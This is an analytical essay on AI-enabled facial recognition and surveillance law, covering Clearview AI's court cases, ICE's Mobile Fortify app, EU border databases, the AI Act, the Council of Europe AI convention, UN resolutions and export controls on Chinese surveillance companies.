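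In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to open a criminal case instead. Executives could be held personally liable and might go to prison, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). That might worry a manager who wants to visit Europe, even if European authorities can't reach the company's bank accounts. The EU's AI Act has also banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build such databases since February 2025, but the ban, like the fines, is hard to enforce if the company and its customers are all abroad.

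Americans have had mixed results from suing Clearview. After a settlement in May 2022, the company blocked pictures it could trace to Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a separate settlement with people whose pictures Clearview had used, because nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to the deal's "meager" benefits (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

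### The British case

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has challenged its fine in court, and its main defence is that its customers are foreign governments. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in Britain and to delete what it had. British clients made 721 searches while trying the service in 2019 and early 2020. By the time of the fine, Clearview's clients were in the United States and other countries, including Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

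The GDPR covers a company based abroad if it uses data in ways related to monitoring the behaviour of people in a country where the regulation applies. It does not cover activities "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that it did no monitoring and that, even if it did, the GDPR did not apply because it served foreign police.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, agreed that Clearview did no monitoring of its own but decided that the law could still apply to it. Clearview's customers were monitoring people, because they used its searches to learn where someone had been, what the person was doing and who they knew, and Clearview's work was closely related to that monitoring. Clearview won on its second argument, because all of its customers were foreign police forces, security agencies or their contractors. One government may not control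 the activities of another, and the tribunal in effect extended that protection to a company that served foreign governments.

The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where Privacy International joined the case on his side. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, argued that a police search and the company's response to it were "two sides of the same coin", so Britain would be indirectly regulating foreign police if it regulated the response. She accepted that her reading would leave large foreign operations free to affect the privacy of millions of Europeans, but said this was a consequence of respect between states.

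In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled against Clearview. The judges saw the officer's uploading of a picture and the company's search of its files as separate tasks, like those of the two sides in any exchange of data. Clearview had also collected and sorted billions of faces before any officer asked for a search. International law can give immunity to a company that acts as a state's agent, but Clearview said it was independent of its clients and nobody's agent. The judges had seen no legal authority for extending immunity to an independent business that sells a service to the police. They read the exemption in the GDPR as referring to powers EU members keep for themselves, such as national security. They also held that automated collection and sorting of faces for later use can be monitoring, even if no human is watching.

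The judges sent the question of whether Clearview deserved the fine back to the lower tribunal, but Clearview appealed before it could be heard. The Court of Appeal held a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026 and has yet to rule. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the point about foreign clients matters only if the court finds that Clearview does no monitoring of its own. Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is plausible, because the company estimated in 2022 that only 2 percent of its images carried location data, so it would struggle to find the British faces. For the same reason, its block on Illinois probably misses many people who live there.

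Clearview's point about respect between states has some force, because other governments can claim the same power as Britain. If Britain may regulate a company that serves American police, China may regulate a British company that serves the police in London. Under its 2021 privacy law, China already claims authority over foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people in China.

But people who fear lock-in should find Clearview's alternative worse. If a company used scraped photographs to find exiled dissidents in London for their home country's secret police, British data protection law would not apply under the reasoning of the 2023 ruling, because the company's only customer would be a foreign security service. Clearview limits its sales to law enforcement and national security work, a description that fits a dictatorship's secret police as well as the FBI. The First-tier Tribunal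 noted that this limit was the company's own choice.

### Face checks on American streets

American immigration officers also search the government's own pictures with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the camera at someone's face and almost instantly sees a name, a date of birth, a nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The 200 million figure now looks low, because Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

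Those databases also cover citizens. They include passport records and state driving licence photographs, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation in Washington, found in an official assessment of the app that nobody can refuse a scan and that the government keeps the new picture for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. The agency that screens passengers at airports says it deletes citizens' face data within 24 hours.

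Officers choose whom to scan with ICE's facial recognition app. Common Dreams summarises videos and documents from 404 Media in which officers often seemed to have little reason to stop someone other than skin colour. A match can lead to arrest and deportation. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE officials had told his staff that a match was "definitive" and that an officer could ignore even a birth certificate (*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*). This is an opponent's account of a briefing, but if it is accurate, the practice is dangerous. In one case the app gave two different names for the same person, and the person's lawyers said both were wrong (*Mobile Fortify*, an encyclopedia entry).

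Remedies are weaker for foreigners. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets only citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, although a later law extended parts of it to citizens of some allied countries. The Constitution's limits on searches protect foreigners living in the United States, but the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in a deportation hearing, which it usually cannot do in a criminal trial. An immigrant who proves that a stop was unlawful may therefore still be deported using evidence from it. Chicago and Illinois have sued over the app, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by Just Futures Law, a legal group that supports immigrants.

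### Europe's external border

The EU runs large biometric systems that exclude its own citizens by design. The Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU and normally keeps them for three years. Eurodac holds data on asylum seekers and people who crossed the border irregularly. Rules that apply from June 2026 add face images to the fingerprints it stores and lower the minimum age for collecting data from 14 to six.

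A match in the Entry/Exit System may show that a visitor has overstayed or is using a second identity, and border guards can then refuse entry. A match in Eurodac may lead authorities to send an asylum seeker back to the country responsible for the claim. EU law lets people in both systems ask for their records, have mistakes corrected and complain to a data protection authority. These rights are better than most of those ICE gives foreigners, but they can be hard to use in time. Travellers refused entry may appeal, but the appeal does not let them in while they wait.

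Some other EU surveillance does not identify individuals. Frontex, the EU's border agency, flies planes and drones over the Mediterranean and passes on the positions of migrant boats. In 2022 Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics concluded that this helped Libyan forces to intercept boats and take the passengers back to detention, where many suffered abuse. Frontex says it alerts rescue centres because lives are in danger. That may well be true of a particular boat, but its passengers may still end up in a Libyan prison. A ban on facial recognition would not affect these flights, so campaigners who focus on biometrics need a separate demand to cover the flights.

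European regulators have sometimes protected migrants. In 2024 Greece's data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over the cameras, motion-detecting software and fingerprint checks it had installed in asylum camps. The authority could enforce this fine, unlike its earlier fine against Clearview, which was more than a hundred times as large.

### The case for checking foreigners

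States have a recognised right to decide who enters, and officials cannot exercise it without knowing who people are. Some travellers use false names or several names, and others have lost their papers or thrown them away. A trafficked child may be unable or too frightened to say who she is. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices many Native American reservations, sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. In these investigations, the person in the picture might want the police to find a match.

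Campaigners can accept much of this and still object to how governments do it. To catch someone with a borrowed passport, a border guard needs only to compare the traveller's face with the passport photo, which requires no database of other people's faces and no scanning in the street. Biometric Update makes a related legal point about Mobile Fortify. Face checks at American ports of entry rest on the government's powers to inspect arriving travellers, and it says those powers do not automatically apply when an officer is working in a city.

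The government's best argument for looking inside the country is that the passport check does not help find people who entered legally and then overstayed. But an officer with a specific reason to suspect someone could ask for documents first and use the app only if the answer left real doubt. The campaigners' necessity test would at least rule out starting with the app.

### Does the lock-in argument have any reason to object?

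On a simple reading, border surveillance does not help make a dictatorship permanent, because a Guatemalan without papers cannot vote a ruler out. Checking passports at an airport also does little to entrench a ruler. Somebody who cares only about permanent dictatorship could therefore accept these systems, just as Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance does not cover foreign intelligence.

The usual reply is that governments later turn such tools on their own citizens. There are documented cases:

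| Tool | First target | Later target | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint records | People in colonial Bengal | Criminal suspects in London, from 1901 | Became routine police work under legal limits |
| Border drones | People crossing into the United States | Protests in Minneapolis, 2020 | The border agency said the drone left once it was not needed |
| Section 702 interception | Foreigners abroad | FBI searches for American protesters and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign | The FBI tightened its rules and later reported far fewer searches |
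| Mobile Fortify | Suspected undocumented immigrants | American protesters | Still in use |

The last case is the most relevant. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, and by February 2026 Bloomberg News was reporting that agents had used the databases while detaining American protesters. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that ICE has claimed authority to use its surveillance tools to investigate networks of people, including citizens, who protest against it. A version of the app for state and local police may reach more than 1,000 agencies.

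Examples like these show that tools can spread from foreigners to citizens, but not how often they do. Nobody has counted the border systems that stayed at the border, and tools that fail to spread are easily forgotten. Spread also need not end in dictatorship. Britain has fingerprinted suspects for more than a century and still changes its government at elections. The FBI's improper searches came to light partly because a court was supervising the programme, and their number then fell. Someone worried about lock-in should therefore ask whether anyone could stop a tool after it had spread.

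Mobile Fortify also shows that a rule protecting only citizens can fail immediately, even if surveillance of foreigners never expands. The app is meant to find out who is a citizen, so an officer cannot exempt citizens from the scan without already knowing the answer. The rule could forbid the government from keeping citizens' pictures, which it currently keeps for 15 years, but it could not spare citizens the scan without limiting scans of everyone.

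Foreigners can also help hold a government to account as journalists, academics, union organisers and protesters, and the government can deport them for it. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. A state that can identify every foreigner at a demonstration can weaken the opposition by deporting them, without acting against any voters. This effect is small in a country where most people are citizens, but it would be large in Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners.

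The lock-in argument therefore supports limits on street scanning, general-purpose face databases and any tool that could help a dictatorship find its exiles, but it gives little reason to oppose passport checks or Frontex's flights. Rights campaigners object to the flights because they help deliver people to abusive jails, an objection that doesn't depend on whether anyone's rule is permanent.

### Do human rights treaties protect people abroad?

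Foreigners inside a country have a stronger claim than foreigners abroad. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States takes the "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions. On this reading, the treaty protects a Guatemalan whom ICE scans in Chicago but not the woman in Leeds, who is outside the United States. However, the Guatemalan cannot enforce the treaty directly, because the United States ratified it on the understanding that people could not rely on it alone in American courts.

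The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads it more broadly. It said in 2004 that a state owes these rights to anyone within its power or effective control, even outside its territory. That year the International Court of Justice advised that the treaty bound Israel in the occupied Palestinian territory, though Israel denies it. In 2014 the committee told the United States that its surveillance should respect privacy whatever the nationality or location of the people it affects. American governments of both parties have kept to the narrow reading since at least 1995.

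"Effective control" is an awkward test for surveillance. It fits a prisoner in a military jail abroad, but an agency can read someone's messages or look up her face without having any physical power over her. The European Court of Human Rights avoided the problem in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). Two men living in the United States and Germany complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages, and the British government replied that people abroad were outside its jurisdiction for this purpose. The court held that any intrusion took place in Britain, where the agency intercepted, searched and used the messages, regardless of where the men lived. Germany's constitutional court had gone further in 2020, ruling that the German intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners' communications even when it spies on them abroad.

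If judges apply the Strasbourg reasoning to faces, British police would have to justify searching for a foreigner's picture just as they would for a Briton's. American agencies would not have to, because the United States is outside the European Convention. Campaigners for a worldwide rule that protects everyone would therefore be asking the United States to give up its reading of the Covenant, while a rule against scanning people on American streets would not require that.

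## What have states agreed about mass surveillance?

Nearly every government, including China's, has accepted a non-binding text that opposes using AI for mass surveillance. The European Union has since passed binding rules, and the Council of Europe, a human rights body, has written a treaty. Both largely exempt the security services, which a government would need most if it were trying to stay in power forever. Democracies asked for many of these exemptions.

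Some democracies resisted limits on surveillance at the UN before anyone there was discussing AI. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the United States and its allies were intercepting communications in bulk. Brazil and Germany, whose leaders had been among the targets, proposed a General Assembly resolution on privacy that linked surveillance of people abroad to human rights violations. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence, pressed for softer language. The Assembly adopted a revised version without a vote that December, expressing concern only about the "negative impact" that such surveillance may have on human rights.

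### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation. Paragraph 26 includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The wording is about as strong as a rights campaigner could want, because it makes no exception for police, borders or national security and protects foreigners as much as citizens.

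China, Russia, India and Britain were all members of UNESCO at the time. The United States and Israel had left at the end of 2018, so the American government had no part in adopting the sentence against AI mass surveillance, which China accepted. The United States rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO's Recommendation is not legally binding, although UNESCO announced that it "explicitly bans" mass surveillance. Member states must put it before their national authorities and report on what they have done about it, but no court can make them follow it.

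The Recommendation also does not define mass surveillance, which helps explain why so many governments could accept it. China's 2021 privacy law allows cameras in public places if public security requires them, so Beijing can describe its network as ordinary policing. London's Metropolitan Police can say the same of cameras used only to find people on a watchlist. Campaigners would disagree with both, but the Recommendation does not settle who is right.

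The Recommendation has had no visible effect on the systems campaigners complain about most, and face scanning has kept expanding in Moscow and London. It may have discouraged some projects before they began, but that would be hard to detect. Its main value is probably rhetorical, because a Chinese diplomat who dismisses limits on mass surveillance as a Western idea has to explain why China accepted one.

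### The General Assembly's resolution of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States wrote it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the resolution asks states to give up, or never start using, any AI system that is "impossible to operate" without breaking human rights law. The same request covers AI that creates "undue risks" to people's rights.

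Very few systems would be "impossible to operate" lawfully, because police can use almost any camera within the law at least some of the time. Even the judges who ruled for Bridges and Glukhin did not outlaw facial recognition itself. A system built to pick out members of an ethnic group for detention would be more likely to qualify, but China denies that it has mistreated the Uyghurs.

A campaigner could reasonably argue that "undue risks" also include those of facial recognition at peaceful protests, given the UN High Commissioner's doubts about its use there. But each government decides for itself which risks are undue, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. This resolution also excludes military AI.

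Tying the limit to human rights law has an advantage over UNESCO's approach because it relies on treaties that do bind most states and that courts have already interpreted. However, it also makes the limit subject to disagreements about those treaties. The United States reads the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights narrowly, so it could promote the resolution without accepting any new limit on foreign intelligence, and the Covenant does not bind China.

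### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act is binding law in all 27 EU countries, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person. A judge or independent authority must approve the search in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police can do none of this unless their country has passed a law allowing it.

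These conditions would rule out much of the facial recognition that police use in Britain, which left the EU before the Act was written. For example, they would not allow the fixed cameras in Croydon that compare everyone who passes with a long general watchlist. The Act therefore sets practical limits on police in democracies.

The Act regulates retrospective searches less strictly. Police need authorisation to search for a suspect, but not to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. That exception covers the most common reason for a search, identifying an unknown person. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. These rules are among the duties for "high-risk" systems, which the EU scheduled to start later than the bans.

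The Act gives people crossing borders less protection. Its preamble excludes border control areas from the definition of public places, so the ban on live scanning does not apply there. Border agencies may use lie detectors and software that estimates the risk a traveller poses if they follow the rules for high-risk systems. They register these systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. As adopted, the Act also gives the EU's migration databases, including the Entry/Exit System and Eurodac, until the end of 2030 to comply.

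The widest gap is the national security exemption. The Act does not apply to a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. A system that the security service shares with detectives investigating burglaries is still covered, because it is not used exclusively for national security. But an interior ministry could run a separate system for its security service, and the Act would not limit whom the service watched with it.

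### Which governments wanted the exceptions

The successive drafts of the Act show where each gap came from. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The member governments agreed their joint position in December 2022, and the directly elected European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. Negotiators settled the differences in December 2023.

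| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Governments, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned completely | Banned, with narrower exceptions |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, except for serious crime with a judge's permission | Allowed, with conditions |
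| Emotion recognition | Allowed | Allowed | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Banned in workplaces and schools |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| National security | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

The member governments, nearly all of them democracies, added the exclusion for national security. They also kept emotion recognition available to police and border guards after Parliament had voted to ban it. France led the campaign for the exclusion and several other governments supported it, according to minutes of closed meetings between EU ambassadors that the journalists' group Investigate Europe obtained and reported on in January 2025. Germany's governing parties, by contrast, had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to seek a European ban on biometric recognition in public places.

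The governments could argue that the exemption only confirmed existing law, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that a surveillance measure does not escape EU law merely because a government adopts it for national security. That ruling probably made an explicit exemption more attractive to countries that wanted to keep the court from reviewing their security services' work.

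They also had a practical argument against Parliament's complete ban on live scanning. The ban would have stopped police from using the technology to find a kidnapped child or an armed attacker on the run, and few ministers would want to defend it after a murder. The exceptions for such emergencies are much easier to justify than the national security exemption, because they specify the purpose, limit the search and require approval from someone outside the police.

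For somebody who fears a permanent dictatorship, the AI Act's national security exemption is worse than a domestic-only rule, which would at least limit what a government can do to its own voters. The exemption depends on the purpose of the surveillance, not on who is being watched, so a leader who calls his opponents a threat to national security can use an exempt system to watch them. The AI Act will not stop him, though other laws may, including the European Convention on Human Rights.

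### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first international treaty on AI meant to bind its parties. It requires them to keep AI consistent with human rights, assess the risks, and give people a remedy when something goes wrong. It doesn't ban any use of AI outright, but each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore keep its surveillance cameras if it considers them compatible with all three.

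Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still comply with human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, so it would not apply to Lavender, the system that Israel's army reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, even though Israel has signed. According to the treaty's explanatory report, ordinary police work is still covered as long as national security is not at stake.

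The clause on national security frees governments from the treaty's additional duties, such as documenting a system, assessing its risks in advance and submitting to oversight, although human rights law still applies. Those duties would matter most for secret systems, because the people under surveillance do not know that they have anything to complain about.

Neither China nor Russia helped draft these exemptions. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the participants in the drafting: all 46 Council members, the European Union, observers including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, and six other countries, among them Israel, Australia and Uruguay. The Council had expelled Russia before the drafting began. Most of the participating states were democracies, though the Council's members include some governments with poor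 democratic records, such as Azerbaijan and Türkiye.

It is harder to tell which countries asked for what. The published drafts do not attribute the national security clause to any one country. Data Phoenix describes 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other organisations as closely involved in developing the treaty, but the news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the drafting had moved into a group open only to governments. The American delegation had reportedly requested this because it did not want to reveal its positions to campaigners.

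According to press reports in early 2024, the United States led the opposition to applying the Council of Europe's AI treaty fully to private companies. Under the compromise, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations to companies directly or address the risks through other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations in which the EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations to companies and Ukraine chose other measures. An American government that ratified the treaty could make the same choice as Ukraine and decide for itself which rules to apply to a company such as Clearview AI.

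### Signed but not in force

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 but was not yet binding on anyone when the Dutch register was copied in late October 2026. The register listed 21 signatures and one ratification. A government that signs a treaty signals that it supports the treaty and may join it, but it accepts the obligations only when it ratifies. The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June.

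According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, more than 50 countries have endorsed the treaty, but the register lists only 20 countries and the EU. Counting all 27 EU members, which have not signed separately, would bring the total to 47.

The one ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Moldova, the Council of Europe confirmed. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel had signed without ratifying.

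China cannot currently join the treaty. Before it takes effect, only the Council's members and states that helped draft it can sign. After that, the Council can invite other countries if every existing party agrees. The treaty was written mainly by democracies and was probably easier to finish without China and Russia, but it does not bind the governments that most worry people who fear lock-in.

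### Human rights in Geneva

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. The meeting was for discussion and could not adopt rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the statements governments made there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates alongside Beijing, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements of Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either.

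The scholars conclude that a global approach based on human rights divides governments. The speeches support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence of what governments will accept. Japan had signed the Council of Europe's convention 17 months earlier. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and invoked human rights law when it spoke for itself. A bloc that includes Uruguay, India, South Africa and Saudi Arabia can jointly say only what every member will tolerate, so its silence on a rights-based approach does not show that every member opposes one.

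The statements had more in common on access to technology. Developing countries want computing power, expertise and a say in the rules, and the scholars think the dialogue could produce real commitments on these. This matters to campaigners seeking votes at the UN, because many governments there worry more about being left without AI than about what the police might do with it.

### A call to control frontier AI

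On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a declaration on frontier AI (the most capable models), reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release a model, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and a possible international institution that could set standards and help verify that states and companies follow them. Under the declaration, AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and its development and use must be "in line with international law".

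The declaration never mentions surveillance or human rights. International law includes human rights law, so a generous reader could say the declaration covers both, but its demands concern models that escape control or help with attacks. They do little to address AI that stays firmly under a government's control. The idea of verification is still relevant, because none of the texts on surveillance gives outsiders a way to check what a government is doing.

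The 22 leaders who signed the declaration at its launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, as well as the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. All but China are democracies. The declaration is still open for signature, so a country's absence after one day does not mean it has refused.

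The American government did explain its general position two days later, when the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The article also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two governments can evidently agree when the subject is a shared technical danger and the agreement does not limit how either treats people at home.

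### The Russian draft

In November Russia proposed its own resolution on AI in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft was meant to support the Geneva dialogue and a scientific panel on AI that the UN had set up at the same time. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The draft nevertheless affirmed that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

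Those words closely follow the resolution that the United States wrote in 2024, and they require little of Russia. That resolution also included a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but even that has not led Russia to switch off its surveillance cameras.

The committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. Opponents included the United States, Britain, the EU countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland and Norway. The objections reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) were on grounds other than human rights. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies over others. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it broke with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Britain objected to the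 lack of consensus, and Canada described its concerns, which Australia and New Zealand shared, as mainly procedural.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had already removed the most contested passages after others accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Geneva summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. According to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), he said the remaining opposition came from states that did not want to prioritise helping developing countries or to criticise the concentration of technology in a few companies and states.

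Both explanations may be partly right. A country can dislike both Russia's attempt to steer a UN process and a text that implies its own companies are too powerful. The draft also calls for stronger "digital sovereignty", which can mean making a small country less dependent on American or Chinese suppliers, or leaving a repressive one free to monitor its own networks without foreign criticism. This ambiguity would worry a rights campaigner much more than the procedural complaints, but it is not among the objections EconoTimes reports.

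EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while РАПСИ and Коммерсантъ report 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 countries, and two other votes in the same batch had totals of 183 and 184. The lower figure would mean that about five countries took part in those votes but not this one. The Russian reports may have used an early count. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

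The countries in between also had mixed motives. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. A country's vote on this text is therefore weak evidence of how it would vote on police cameras.

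### Why regime type predicts so little

If democracies generally favoured limits on AI and autocracies generally opposed them, their records on these texts would look different from each other. They overlap a great deal:

| Country | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Council of Europe convention | Finland and Norway's call, at its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Accepted | Signed | Signed |
| Britain | Accepted | Signed | Did not sign |
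| United States | Not a member | Signed | Did not sign |
| Israel | Not a member | Signed | Did not sign |
| India | Accepted | Has not signed | Did not sign |
| China | Accepted | Cannot yet join | Did not sign |
| United Arab Emirates | Accepted | Cannot yet join | Signed |
| Kazakhstan | Accepted | Cannot yet join | Signed |

The convention's column separates democracies from autocracies fairly well, but largely because of who was invited. For the other texts, a better guide to a government's support is whether the text would stop it from doing something it wants to do. China could accept UNESCO's sentence because nobody can enforce it. The United Arab Emirates could call for tests on frontier models without changing how it uses its own cameras. The United States could sign a human rights treaty that exempts national security, and could promote human rights wording that it interprets as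 not covering people abroad.

The AI Act is the main exception. EU governments accepted a law that restricts their police, even though they had asked for a weaker one, because the European Parliament had an equal say. Campaigners who could not get into the governments' meetings could lobby members of Parliament. Parliament failed to remove the security exemption, but it won the ban on scraping faces and tighter conditions on live scanning. At the UN, and in the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, only governments had a vote on the limits to their own powers.

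## Does it help to single out autocracies?

A selective measure does not need the consent of the government it targets. The United States can stop its companies from supplying a Chinese police bureau without asking China or winning a vote at the UN. This appeals to people who fear lock-in, because a ruler who means to stay in power forever is unlikely to sign a treaty that would prevent it. Governments now use several such measures, which differ in whether the target could escape them by treating people better:

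| Measure | Target | What it restricts | Could the target escape it by improving its record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List, 2019 additions | Police in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies | Purchases of American goods, software and technology | In principle |
| EU export rules of 2021 | Buyers outside the EU, judged case by case | Sales of covert surveillance technology | Yes |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | Buyers likely to commit serious abuses | Nothing directly, since it is a voluntary promise | Yes |
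| American limits on AI chips | Mainly China | Sales of advanced chips and the tools to make them | No |

### Blacklisting Chinese surveillance companies

In October 2019 the US government added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang as the reasons. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in the region. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

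Anyone sending these organisations goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default for nearly everything. A committee of government departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The list restricts only what the companies buy, so Hikvision can still supply cameras to any foreign police force.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 listed Chinese firms from many industries with similar unlisted ones. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. They found no clear effect on solvency and concluded that listing shrinks firms but does not usually close them. That conclusion is less secure than the others because the sample included only firms with at least three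 years of data after listing, so it left out any that failed quickly.

The surveillance companies seem to have done better than this average. Hikvision (2026) reported revenue of 92.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) for 2025, roughly 60 percent more than in 2019. Overseas business made up 29 percent of the 2025 total. The company might have grown faster without the listing. A year after the decision, Feng and Xue reported in the South China Morning Post that the listing had disrupted supplies to SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu less than feared. The companies had a bigger problem at home, where they depended on government orders for surveillance cameras and the market had become saturated.

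There is also little sign that the listing changed how the police behave. The Xinjiang police platform was still expanding when Sania and colleagues studied it. But a government may also blacklist a police force to keep its own companies from taking part in the abuse, and the listing can do that even if the police find other suppliers.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

Amodei worries that China exports its surveillance technology to other autocracies, where AI-enabled repression might then become the default. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, looked for evidence of this in 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. They began with the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, searched for other deals by the same companies, then added companies from a financial database.

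China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together they accounted for only 28 percent of all deals, and the other 34 exporting countries accounted for the rest. Germany was second to China in "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

The researchers tested whether the buyer's form of government mattered by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomics products, to account for some pairs of countries trading more than others. By this comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. China's other advanced exports showed no similar pattern, and Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference in surveillance AI sales.

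When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal with China that year rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, which suggests that some governments were making both kinds of purchase to strengthen their control.

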